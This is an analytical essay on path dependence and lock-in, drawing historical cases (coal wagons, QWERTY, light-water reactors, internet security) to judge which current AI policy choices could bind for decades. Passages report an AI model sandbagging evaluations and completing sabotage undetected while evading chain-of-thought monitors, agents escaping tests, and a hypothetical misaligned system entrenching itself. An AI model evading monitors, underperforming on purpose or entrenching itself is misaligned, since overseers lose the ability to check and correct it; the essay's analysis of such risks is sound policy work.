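Finally, people who benefit from an arrangement defend it. In 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked the "silly little bobtailed" wagons that carried coal on British railways. Many belonged to mining companies, and regulations required the railways either to carry even antiquated wagons at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. Puffert cites an estimate by the historian Peter Scott that larger wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. But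 a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone, and the compensation made scrapping them expensive. The small wagons survived until the government nationalised the railways and the mines after the Second World War.

### How chance can pick a winner

Arthur's model shows that the order in which people choose between technologies can decide which one wins, even if everyone is rational. Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each must immediately make a permanent choice. Suppose half of them value A at 10 and B at 7, and the other half the reverse. Each adoption of a technology adds 0.5 to its value for everyone who arrives later.

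Someone who naturally prefers B will choose A instead when

7 + 0.5 × *n*<sub>A</sub> > 10 + 0.5 × *n*<sub>B</sub>, or *n*<sub>A</sub> − *n*<sub>B</sub> > 6

where *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of earlier adopters. Until one technology is more than 6 ahead, everyone follows their own taste, and A's lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin. Once the lead reaches 7, everyone chooses A and the lead can only grow. B can win in the same way. On average it takes 49 arrivals (7 × 7) for one of them to win.

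If A is ahead by *d*, with *d* no more than 7, its chance of winning is (7 + *d*) / 14. The table also gives the subsidy that would persuade the next person who naturally prefers B to choose A.

| A's lead | Chance that A wins | Subsidy needed for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | none |
| 1 | 57% | none |
| 4 | 79% | none |
| 7 | 100% without a subsidy | more than 0.5 |
| 20 | 100% without a subsidy | more than 7 |
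| 100 | 100% without a subsidy | more than 47 |

A government that wanted to keep B in use could do so very cheaply when A's lead reached 7. If it waited until the lead was 100, it would have to offer nearly five times what B was worth to its first adopter, and keep paying until most of the lead had disappeared. This example illustrates the argument about early choices, although a real government would not know the numbers.

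The result depends on the feedback. Without the extra 0.5 for each adoption, people would always follow their own tastes, and after 10,000 arrivals A's share would almost certainly be within two percentage points of half. Some technologies even become less attractive as they spread. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive once engineers have used the best sites for dams. Arthur shows that chance events average out in such cases.

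Lock-in isn't always a mistake, either. In this example, A's victory disappoints the people who prefer B, but B's victory would have disappointed just as many others. Arthur also gave an example, which Puffert reproduces, in which lock-in reduces the total value people get. A is worth 10 to its first adopters and gains 1 with every ten adoptions. B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 with every ten. Each person chooses A because it is worth more at that moment. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, while B would have been worth 31 if everyone had chosen it. Over 100 adopters, A produces a total value of 1,450, while B would have produced 1,750.

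### When lock-in is an avoidable mistake

In 1995 two economists, Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, objected that real markets have a remedy. Someone who knew B's potential could buy the rights to it, sell it below cost to the first adopters and recover the loss later. B creates more value in the end, so its owner could afford to outbid the owner of A. (They print 2,090 as B's total, but Arthur's table adds up to 1,750, which leaves their conclusion intact.)

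The remedy needs somebody with foresight and somebody who owns the better technology. Arthur had assumed that nobody owned either of the competing technologies. Puffert adds that foresight is usually poor when products are new and markets untested. Owners who do see ahead may also exploit lock-in, because a company gains from locking customers into its product whether or not that product is the best one. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* quotes Eric Schmidt, then at Sun Microsystems, as saying that the company launched its programming language Java "based on Arthur's ideas".

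Liebowitz and Margolis also distinguished three degrees of path dependence. A town might build its only bridge at the northern end, and the roads and shops that grow up around it would then make the bridge very costly to move.

- First degree: the southern site would have been no better. The early choice lasts, but nobody loses by it.
- Second degree: the southern site turns out to be better, because of a factory that nobody could have predicted. The town regrets its choice, but it chose sensibly with what it knew.
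- Third degree: surveyors had reported that the southern site was better and affordable, and the town built in the north anyway.

Only the town that ignored its surveyors shows why people should choose more carefully now. If both sites were equally good, choosing carefully would not have improved the outcome. If nobody could have predicted the factory, a campaign for early action would only have led the town to make the same mistake sooner. The early-choices argument therefore depends on cases of the third degree, in which people could at the time have recognised and avoided the worse outcome.

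Liebowitz and Margolis set a strict standard by requiring that someone know the alternative is better. For policy, a good reason to think so should be enough, because governments rarely have more. People can also be at fault for not finding out. If a survey was cheap and the town never sent surveyors, its ignorance was avoidable. Liebowitz and Margolis distrust such claims because nobody can say how good electric cars would be if companies had invested in them from 1900. They are right about a century of imagined research, but their objection is much weaker when a short study could have informed a decision.

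David has called the third-degree category incoherent, and Puffert thinks it misses most of what interests historians about path dependence. But Puffert grants that the category is useful for judging what governments should do, which is how it is used here.

Timing also matters. When collieries first bought their own wagons in the mid-nineteenth century, the arrangement suited both them and the railways. By 1915 Veblen could see the problem, but the wagons, sidings and legal rights had come to depend on one another. If there was an avoidable mistake, it was the failure to change the arrangement later. Puffert is not sure there was one, because Scott did not estimate what changing the owners' rights would have cost.

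### The keyboard

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1867 Christopher Sholes applied for a patent on a typewriter whose typebars jammed when struck in quick succession. He rearranged the letters by trial and error to reduce the jams, and mechanics at the arms maker Remington completed the layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Some rival machines had no typebars to jam and used a layout called "Ideal", whose home row of ten letters could spell more than 70 per cent of English words.

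David argues that touch typing decided the contest between keyboard layouts. When it appeared in the late 1880s, its inventors adapted it to Remington's keyboard. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and typists learned the layout that offices had. Changing a keyboard was cheaper for manufacturers than retraining was for typists, so manufacturers switched to the layout typists knew. David concluded that competition had settled too early on "the wrong system". His main evidence was a layout that August Dvorak and a colleague patented in 1932. US Navy experiments in the 1940s suggested that the cost of retraining typists on it could be recovered within ten days.

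Liebowitz and Margolis attacked this evidence in a 1990 paper, "The Fable of the Keys". According to Puffert, they showed that the experiments behind the largest claims were dubious, and they cited studies that gave Dvorak's layout an advantage of 2 to 6 per cent at most. Donald Norman, a specialist in ergonomics, puts the advantage at about 10 per cent. Its size affects whether retraining is worthwhile. If retraining takes 100 hours, a typist who becomes 40 per cent more productive, the top of the range that Apple once advertised, regains that time after 250 hours of typing. With a gain of 5 per cent, it takes 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time typing, so few people would retrain.

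But Liebowitz and Margolis did not answer David's account of how QWERTY won. They suggested that manufacturers could have taught typists other layouts, but gave no evidence that any had done so while touch typing was new. So an accident of timing probably did help QWERTY win, though the damage seems small. It is also unclear whether choosing QWERTY was an avoidable mistake. Typewriter makers in the 1890s could not have chosen Dvorak's layout, which came about four decades later. They could have chosen the Ideal layout, but David does not measure how much time it would have saved.

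### The reactor

Nuclear power is a higher-stakes example. Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and slow the neutrons. Yet gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes light water's dominance largely to the US Navy, which adopted the design early and developed it heavily for submarines. When a civilian market emerged, light water had a long head start, and it was entrenched before other designs were ready.

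Arthur's model, in which adopters arrive in random order, fits this history poorly because one very large customer made the decisive choice for its own purposes. Government money then reinforced that choice. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) estimates that the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for about 20 per cent of federal research spending just after the war, and that power reactors received around 40 per cent of the commission's research budget. Puffert, summarising Cowan, adds that Washington rushed light water reactors into civilian use because, during the Cold War, it valued a quick demonstration of peaceful nuclear power more than the search for the best design.

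Cowan says that light-water reactors are considered inferior, and he argues that other designs might have surpassed them with equal development. Those designs never received it, so nobody can test his argument. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* makes the more serious claim that dependence on light-water reactors kept engineers from developing a safer design, even after severe accidents.

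The American government could have paid for a longer comparison of reactor designs before committing to one, so its ignorance may have been avoidable. But the case is awkward for advocates of urgent action, because light-water reactors became entrenched partly through the government's haste. A slower start might have kept more designs in competition.

### The internet

The early internet is the case that policymakers have applied most directly to AI. After vetoing SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked three academics to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which resulted from that study, argues that early choices about a technology's design and governance can shape it for decades.

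The internet's first protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data, served a small community whose members trusted one another. Specialists warned early that this was risky. A 1976 article documented 339 computer crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and suggested ways to improve security. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program, or worm, apparently to count the machines on the network. It compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day, and he could not stop it. The courts convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained. The internet then passed from a defence research agency to commercial providers, and many more companies, governments and users gained a stake in how it worked. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that by 2002 the security flaws had effectively become locked in.

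This comes closer to an avoidable mistake than the keyboard does, because the warnings came before the network grew large. But the warnings don't establish that there was a workable alternative. According to the 1976 article, the complexity of existing operating systems made security very difficult to achieve. Bommasani and colleagues do not show that a more secure design was affordable, or that a network with stricter controls would have spread as widely. They are also unclear about the damage. They put the annual cost to the United States at "millions of dollars" and then estimate consumers' losses at 0.9 to 4.1 per cent of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions. Some of those losses would surely have happened under any design.

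The internet's flaws could also be repaired. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point to safer browsers and operating systems, automated testing, quicker patching and rewards for people who report bugs. These measures reduced the danger without replacing the internet's foundations. Lock-in here meant decades of expensive repair, which is bad but far from permanent.

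Bommasani and colleagues accept that AI differs from the internet, partly because developers can test it in isolation and have more control over its release. Isolation has looked less dependable since OpenAI's agents escaped from their tests in July 2026. Still, the comparison with the internet shows only that an early security choice can become hard to change. It takes separate evidence to show whether a particular choice about AI would also become hard to change.

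### A restriction that did not last

Early choices by governments can also be reversed. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can read them. Officials feared it would help criminals. They imposed export controls, proposed "backdoors" that would always give the government access to private communications, and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back these restrictions. Encryption later became the basis of online shopping and banking.

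The mechanisms of lock-in were mostly absent here, or worked against the government. The export ban did not become more useful to people as more of them obeyed it, and encryption became more valuable with every bank and shop that used it. Courts and officials could also lift the ban without anyone replacing equipment. The backdoors might have been harder to reverse if manufacturers had built them into telephones and networks across the country, because removing them would have been expensive and the police forces that relied on them would probably have resisted.

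How hard an early choice is to reverse depends less on whether it is a law or a technical standard than on how much has come to rely on it and whether the people who would gain from a change can act together. Regulation did much to keep Britain's small coal wagons in service. North American railways had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s, but they quickly agreed on a common one when demand for long-distance traffic grew.

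### How common are clear cases?

Nobody has a reliable count of how often early choices fix later outcomes. David said that his keyboard story was only an illustration and did not establish "how much of the world works this way". Liebowitz and Margolis found no convincing documented case of a market error that persisted when people could have corrected it. Puffert, who is much more sympathetic to the theory, wrote in 2008 that it was not yet possible to assess its overall importance.

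Famous examples cannot show how often early choices lock in bad outcomes, because people remember them for being strange. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 early choices lock in a bad outcome, and people easily correct or outgrow the other 950. If 20 of the 50 become famous, but only 5 of the 950 do, 80 per cent of the famous cases will be bad lock-ins, although the true rate is 5 per cent.

Some of the stories are also doubtful, including the often-used example of videotape formats. IIASA, the Austrian research institute that published Arthur's first paper on the subject, says VHS won although its rival Beta was technically better. But Liebowitz and Margolis found that reviewers had rated VHS's picture better in two comparisons, Beta's better in one, and the two equal in another. VHS tapes also recorded for longer, which many buyers wanted. Beta had almost the whole American market to itself for nearly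 two years but lost that early lead, and by mid-1979 VHS was outselling it by more than two to one.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because people rarely notice an alternative that never had a chance to develop. Arthur suggests that steam might have been a better choice than petrol for cars, and cites a 1970 NASA study which found that a steam engine could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. If steam was better, one of the largest industries in the world adopted the worse engine, and hardly anyone regrets it. But a study of an engine that nobody mass-produced is weak evidence, and the number of better alternatives lost this way could be large or close to zero.

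The doubts about avoidable lock-in apply mainly to private markets. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) acknowledge that less is known about choices made outside them. Their argument is also weaker there, because laws and treaties have no owner who could profit by moving everyone to better ones. Liebowitz and Margolis also note that politicians sometimes deliberately make an arrangement hard to change so that the parties to a bargain cannot escape it. Avoidable lock-in is therefore plausibly more common in public policy than in markets, and governments played a large part in the reactor and coal wagon cases. But a few cases are not enough to estimate the general probability that an early government choice will become a lasting mistake.

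## Which of today's AI choices could still bind in twenty years?

Stephenson's railway gauge and the light-water reactor lasted because so much else came to depend on them. Some choices about AI may last for the same reason and others will not, so the early-choices argument has to be judged one choice at a time. The case for acting early is strongest when a choice meets three tests: reversing it gets harder over time, nobody will later be able to reverse it alone, and people can already tell which option is better.

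The test of recognition is the hardest to apply, because in hindsight it is easy to say what somebody should have known. We can use social media to check how much regulators can know early on.

### What regulators could have known about social media

Sanders and Schneier (2025) argue in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* that Americans now face choices about AI that they once faced about social media and got wrong. The choices include who is liable when people use a technology to get around the law, how far to protect personal data, and whether users can take their data elsewhere. Sanders and Schneier think Americans could have debated these questions almost 20 years ago, soon after Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, but never did.

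Regulators could have foreseen some of the problems with social media in 2006. Facebook charged its users nothing and earned its money from their attention and personal data, so regulators could have predicted that it would try to collect as much of both as possible. They also had a precedent for making it easier for users to leave. Since 2003, Americans had been able to keep their mobile number when they changed phone companies, and a rule letting people take their contacts to a rival network would have applied the same idea.

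Other harms were much harder to foresee. Apple had not yet released the iPhone, so nobody could have measured how checking a feed all day affects teenagers. Researchers still argue about the size of the effect.

The European Union was also able to act late on privacy. It adopted a comprehensive law about ten years after Facebook opened up, and American companies now limit the data they collect and ask for consent, though only for their European users. Europeans went without these protections for a decade. Dependence on a platform has been harder to undo, because people who leave a network still lose the following they built there.

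Early regulators could therefore have recognised rules that addressed a visible business incentive or kept customers free to leave, but they could not have written good rules against harms specific to products that did not exist yet. The table applies this standard and the other two tests to seven choices about AI.

| Choice | Does reversal get more expensive? | Who could reverse it? | Is the better choice clear now? | Could it bind in twenty years? |
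|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model's weights | Impossible from the first day | Nobody | Sometimes, after testing | The release will, but its effects usually won't |
| Letting AI reasoning become unreadable | Yes, through competition | Leading developers together | Largely | Possible, but the danger is nearer |
| Chip export controls | The controls no, their effects yes | The US government, for the controls only | No, it depends on when AI arrives | Plausible |
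| Federal pre-emption of state laws | Probably | Congress | Disputed | Plausible |
| Data centres and power plants | Yes, once built | Owners, at a loss | No | The buildings will, but their effect on AI is doubtful |
| Relying on one AI supplier | Yes | Each customer now, fewer later | Mostly | Likely for some firms |
| Starting a research field late | Yes | Nobody can recover the lost years | Often | Yes, for slow-growing fields |

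### Published weights and readable reasoning

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall them. If 10,000 people downloaded the file, then even a recall that reached 99.9 per cent of them would leave ten copies, and anyone with one of those could copy it to replace all the others.

But an irreversible act need not have long-lasting effects. The effect of a release depends on when another developer would have published an equally good model. Suppose that would have happened seven months later, the upper end of the lag that AISI measured between closed and open models in hacking. The release then brings the model's dangers forward by seven months, and by 2046 hardly anyone will be using either model, though a virus built during those seven months could have lasting effects. Open models also do some good. In *Up the Stack*, a July 2026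 essay on the AI business, Narayanan and Kapur count competition from cheaper models among the reasons that AI companies will struggle to charge much more than their costs.

Delaying release is most clearly the better choice when a model's dangerous abilities are far ahead of those of every open rival, because its developer can test for them first and still publish the model later. The fact that an ordinary release can't be undone is a weak reason to expect it to have effects in twenty years.

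The choice of whether to keep AI reasoning readable is less final but more pressing. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can compute only so far in a single step. To solve a hard problem, it writes an intermediate result on a kind of scratchpad, reads it back and continues. Researchers call these notes the chain of thought. Because the notes are in ordinary language, people and monitoring software can check them for signs that a model intends to misbehave. Mikulik and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warned that this advantage may be fragile and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

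OpenAI then changed the design. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, reports that part of GPT-6 Astra is a "looped" network. It passes intermediate results through the same block of layers several times without producing text in between, so some of the reasoning is never written out. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the use of loops so that the reasoning stays readable. Several of the experts who objected worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, which other companies might follow and extend.

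OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text.

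The same document reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is encouraging, but if the flags came partly from reading the model's reasoning, a model that reveals less of it would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

Not all of the decline is a choice, so a ban on loops would preserve only part of what people can now read. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published in November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied two rough indicators of how hard a model is to monitor: how well it reasons without writing anything down, and how well it can control what it writes. Models that are better at predicting text do better on the first, as do models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding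 successful attempts, can raise the second, as can training on text that other models produced. The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor as developers build more intelligent ones.

Ord would still ban AI reasoning that people cannot monitor today. He thinks giving up readable reasoning for a modest gain in efficiency is a terrible trade, and he puts much of his hope in a moral norm against it. He points out that nobody inspects every laboratory for human cloning, yet hardly anyone attempts it, mainly because most researchers do not want to. He also thinks a norm like this becomes harder to violate the longer it survives, so path dependence could protect a good choice here.

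The comparison with cloning is weak because developers would have a strong financial reason to keep using looped models. According to Kahn, studies have found that these models can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. If gains that large held for leading models, a company that kept to the ordinary design would pay between two and ten times as much for computing to get the same result. Any developer could return to readable reasoning in its next model, but none would want to do so alone, and developers would be more tempted to stay with loops as customers got used to the lower price. Daniel Kokotajlo has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard, with technical specifications as well as goodwill.

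The norm has also lost some of its defenders inside OpenAI. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that the company dismissed three safety employees around the start of October, after they raised concerns about hidden reasoning. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, are the first two names on the 2025 warning. OpenAI says that the three mishandled sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. The three employees dispute this account.

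Of the seven choices, whether to keep AI reasoning readable probably has the least time left. The better option is fairly clear, since readable reasoning is less efficient but makes accidents easier to detect and explain. The choice itself is less likely to still bind in 2046, because developers replace their designs every few years. The lasting harm would come from what unmonitored systems did in the meantime.

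### Chips, state laws and buildings

The United States government can lift its controls on chip exports to China at any time, but doing so wouldn't remove the factories and expertise that China may have built up in response. Ord notes in his Forethought essay that by 2035 China would have had 13 years to get good at making chips. He adds that the White House considered this danger when it drafted the controls but was thinking about shorter timelines.

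Whether the controls are wise therefore depends on when transformative AI arrives, which nobody knows. They may still be holding China back if it arrives within a few years, but may have helped China advance if it arrives in the late 2030s. Ord presents this backfire as a possibility and does not try to show that the controls caused any particular Chinese advance. China might have built the same industry without them. The effects could easily last twenty years, but it is hard to see now what the right choice is.

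Federal pre-emption would stop American states from making their own AI laws. Sanders and Schneier wrote in December 2025 that Congress had rejected such a moratorium "for now", and that California had passed new AI rules despite heavy industry lobbying. They say Congress has wavered over social media and privacy while the states have acted. If Congress blocked the states and then passed nothing itself, much of the country's AI law would disappear at once.

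Congress could repeal pre-emption later, but the history of Section 230 suggests that it might not. That federal provision, which largely shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post, dates from the 1990s and is still in force. Legislators adopted it before Facebook existed, and whole companies have since grown up under its protection. Companies that had built their business around an absence of state AI laws would likewise defend pre-emption, as the owners of Britain's coal wagons defended their rights.

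There are respectable arguments for pre-emption. Fifty different laws are expensive to obey, especially for small developers, and a state can entrench a mistake as easily as Congress can. A serious national standard might be better than what the states would do. Pre-empting state laws without replacing them looks much worse, partly because legislators could no longer learn from the states' experiments. Pre-emption could well bind for twenty years, but nobody can say whether it is the wrong choice without seeing what would replace the state laws.

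The largest sums are going into buildings. Narayanan and Kapur cite projections that companies will invest $4–8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. The chips will need replacing long before 2046, but the data centres may still be standing, and a power plant built to supply them could run for decades. Its owner will want to keep it running, since closing it early means losing the investment.

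Overbuilding need not trap everyone else, though. In the late 1990s, telecom companies expanded fibre capacity 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices collapsed and investors lost roughly $2 trillion, but later businesses made good use of the cheap capacity. The better choice is also hard to recognise, because it depends on how much computing people will want in ten or fifteen years. Narayanan and Kapur's figures point to a less direct effect that may matter more. If AI companies had to recover even the lower sum over five years with a profit margin of 5 per cent, they would need annual revenue of

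$4 trillion / (5 × 0.05) = $16 trillion

The higher sum would require twice as much, about a quarter of today's world output. Selling AI as a commodity can hardly bring in that much, so the companies have a strong reason to make customers dependent on them.

### Suppliers and research fields

Customers currently depend little on any one AI company. Narayanan and Kapur observe that the leading models perform similarly and that software lets customers switch between them with almost no effort. They expect this to change as AI companies move from selling access to a model to selling products built around it. Such a product accumulates a firm's documents, conversation history and ways of working. The extreme case is the AI agent sold as a "digital worker", which comes to hold every team's unwritten knowledge. Narayanan and Kapur argue that a firm cannot drop such an agent unless someone has made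 that knowledge portable.

A hypothetical firm could save $300,000 a year for five years, or $1.5 million in all, by moving to a cheaper supplier. Moving would cost $200,000 today, plus $400,000 for every year in which the firm's records and routines build up around its present supplier. After three years, moving costs $1.4 million and is still just worthwhile. After four, it costs $1.8 million, so the firm stays, and its supplier can raise prices without losing it.

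Ordinary business software suggests how long lock-in can last. According to Narayanan and Kapur, its sellers have kept gross margins of 75 per cent or more for decades, partly because switching is hard. They also list reasons why AI companies might fail to do the same. Most of the data that would tie a customer down is already in other companies' systems, OpenAI's attempt at an app store did not succeed, and experienced buyers will insist on portability before they sign. Open standards might also keep the software that coordinates agents easy to replace.

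Even so, this choice does well on all three tests. Leaving gets more expensive each year. A customer can act alone today but may later need a regulator's help. And the better option resembles the one visible in 2006, because rules that keep customers free to leave don't require anyone to know what AI will look like in 2046. Narayanan and Kapur say such rules should come early, before the lock-in compounds. Narayanan is also one of the two scholars who expect AI to transform the economy over decades, so a person can expect slow change and still argue for early action.

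For research fields, delay is the mistake that is hard to undo. AI governance, Allan Dafoe's field, took about a decade to grow. Suppose a similar field grows from 10 people to 300 in a decade, or about 40 per cent a year. If it starts five years late and grows at the same rate, it will have only about 55 people by the end of that decade. More money might speed up the growth, but it can't instantly produce people with ten years' experience.

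Starting a field carries fairly little risk even if its founders are wrong about the details, because anyone who has chosen badly can leave. But it can be hard to know what to specialise in. Ord points out that there were no large language models nine years ago, and someone who specialised narrowly in the AI of that time might have little use for that knowledge now. General skills, such as knowing how treaties work or how to test a complicated system, are likely to last longer. Early researchers also train later ones, so they can pass on their blind spots. Ord's further reason for starting now, as given by Forethought, is that few people yet work on AI safety and governance, so each newcomer adds more than one who joins later.

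### Could values or power become permanent?

The effects considered so far would last for decades, but some philosophers claim that advanced AI could fix the values or rulers of a society for as long as civilisation lasts. MacAskill sets out this claim in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), drawing on *AGI and Lock-in*, an earlier analysis by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman.

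Those three say a feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. The feature may keep changing. For example, if either the United States or China became permanently dominant, its system of government might change many times, but which country won could still narrow the range of possible futures.

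Their central case is an AGI that enforces a constitution. Suppose one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AGI whose goal is to uphold the constitution, and builds all military and police robots to obey the AGI. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so nobody can destroy them all, and occasionally reloads the original to check that the working versions' goals have not drifted. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask what they meant.

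Regimes of the past have ended because rulers died, their successors wanted different things, subjects rebelled, outsiders invaded or new inventions upset the balance of power. MacAskill argues that technology could remove all these causes. Most of the steps depend on transformative AI:

| Step | Does it need transformative AI? |
|---|---|
| A group takes power and holds it for ten years | No |
| A constitution shapes a country for centuries | No; the American one has done so for over 250 years, by MacAskill's count |
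| An AGI enforces a constitution indefinitely | Yes, and people must be able to control its goals |
| Rulers stop ageing or copy their minds | Yes, on MacAskill's assumptions |
| Rulers design citizens who never want to rebel | Yes |
| Invention runs its course and stops causing upheavals | Yes, if it is to happen soon |
| Settlers hold distant star systems against any attacker | Yes, if it is to happen soon |

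MacAskill connects the first two rows to the others through what he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for 10 years might use them to make itself secure for the next 20, and use those to secure the following 40. If a regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling in every decade, it has a 35 per cent chance of surviving a century and only a 4 per cent chance of surviving three. But suppose its chance of falling is 10 per cent in the first ten years, 5 per cent in the next 20, 2.5 per cent in the next 40, and continues to halve. Then its chance of never falling is

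0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 81 per cent

So the argument works only if the danger to a regime keeps shrinking as the periods get longer. No past regime has managed that, but MacAskill thinks a future one could because it would have AGI.

How likely this is depends on the same disputed forecasts as before. MacAskill cites a Metaculus estimate of a 77 per cent chance of AGI by 2045, far above what the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect on their more demanding definition. In a shorter version of the argument, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better…*, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at over one in three. His conclusion is more moderate than the scenarios suggest, since he expects events this century to settle only about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future will be.

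Nobody should trust an AGI to guard a constitution for a thousand years without being able to verify its goals, and OpenAI's results with Astra suggest that one of the best current methods for doing so is getting weaker. Weaker verification makes deliberate lock-in harder, but it also makes it easier for a system with the wrong goals to go unnoticed, and such a system might entrench itself. A reader of MacAskill's shorter post raised a different doubt, that the power to redesign oneself and one's descendants would make society less stable. That seems right unless somebody controls how people use the power, so these two routes to lock-in probably depend on power already being concentrated.

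The enormous stakes in this argument apply only to early AI choices that could bear on permanent lock-in. Those choices affect who holds power when transformative AI arrives, or whether people can check whom an AI system serves. Of the seven choices, readable reasoning is the clearest case. Chip controls may be another, although it is uncertain whether they would make lock-in more or less likely. By contrast, a company stuck with an expensive supplier until 2046 loses money whether or not AGI arrives, and the loss won't matter in a thousand years.

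### Will today's choices wash out?

The main objection to this is that the world changes too much for present choices to keep their effects. Ord's sketch of 2035 partly supports this objection. By then, a financial bubble may have burst and destroyed today's leading AI companies, and China may have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its biggest source of chips. In the nine years before he wrote, the world went through a pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine. AI developers also adopted an entirely new kind of model, so a detailed AI law from 2017 would have contained little that applied to ChatGPT.

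The strength of the objection depends on how often such upheavals erase the effects of a choice. If the chance of that is 5 per cent a year, the effects have a 36 per cent chance of lasting twenty years. At 2 per cent a year, they have a 67 per cent chance, and at 10 per cent a year, a 12 per cent chance. Nobody has measured these rates for AI policy, but they surely differ between choices. A right to move one's data is more likely to last than a rule that names today's companies or designs, because it applies to whichever companies come next.

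Ord's sketch also includes unintended effects that grow with time, such as a Chinese chip industry that the export controls encouraged, and the lost influence of people who warned about AI too early. A policy's intended effects can fade while its side effects grow, so the objection gives us more reason to doubt our plans than to stop worrying about their consequences.

According to Forethought, MacAskill answers the objection by arguing that constant change in the past does not guarantee constant change in the future. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest. The comparison is logically fair, but nearly all his reasons for expecting history to settle down soon require transformative AI. Someone who expects only slow, ordinary progress over the next twenty years has little reason to fear permanent lock-in, but still has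 reason to care about software contracts and federal statutes, which have often lasted for decades without AI.

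## When waiting is wise and when it is not

Even a choice that could bind for decades may be better made later. A government that waits can learn whether a danger is real and which remedy works, and it avoids paying for rules that turn out to be unnecessary. The last two premises of the slow-change argument, that people can correct mistakes as they learn from them and that early action is costly or likely to be wrong, rely on these advantages. Both premises hold for some dangers but not others, depending mainly on how much a late response can still achieve and whether anyone responds when a warning comes.

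### What waiting is worth

Economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the value of waiting in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers whether to develop a natural area. Nobody can restore a cleared forest if people later come to value it more, but a developer who waits can still clear it next year. Arrow and Fisher showed that a planner should therefore allow clearing only if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss by some margin, even if the planner doesn't mind taking risks. In *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, published the same year, Claude Henry similarly found that a planner who replaces uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible choices too often.

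The margin reflects option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Waiting has this value only if people will learn something useful in time, and Ord doubts that they will in the case of AI timelines.

An invented example shows how this works for an AI rule. The rule costs 10. There is a 20 per cent chance of a harm of 100, which the rule prevents completely if the government adopts it now. Alternatively, the government can wait for a warning and adopt the rule only if the harm is really on its way. A late rule also costs 10, but it prevents only a share *f* of the harm. So

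cost of acting now = 10

expected cost of waiting = 0.2 × (10 + 100 × (1 − *f*))

If a late rule worked as well as an early one, *f* would be 1 and waiting would cost only 2. The option to wait would be worth 8, because four times out of five the government would never have to pay for the rule. But if a late rule prevents only 30 per cent of the harm, waiting costs 16, and acting now is better. The two choices cost the same when a late rule prevents 60 per cent of the harm (*f* = 0.6).

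A third choice is to prepare while waiting. Suppose the government spends 2 now on preparation, such as training inspectors, and this raises *f* from 0.3 to 0.8. The total expected cost is then 2 + 0.2 × (10 + 20) = 8, less than the cost of either acting now or simply waiting.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Adopt the rule now | 10 |
| Wait, and a late rule prevents 30% of the harm | 16 |
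| Wait, and a late rule prevents 60% | 10 |
| Wait, and a late rule prevents 80% | 6 |
| Prepare for 2, and a late rule then prevents 80% | 8 |
| Wait, and no warning comes before the harm | 20 |

Real dangers differ widely in *f*. Circuit breakers introduced after the Flash Crash could still prevent most of the damage from later crashes, so little was lost by waiting. But once the weights of a dangerous model are public, *f* depends entirely on how well people can defend themselves.

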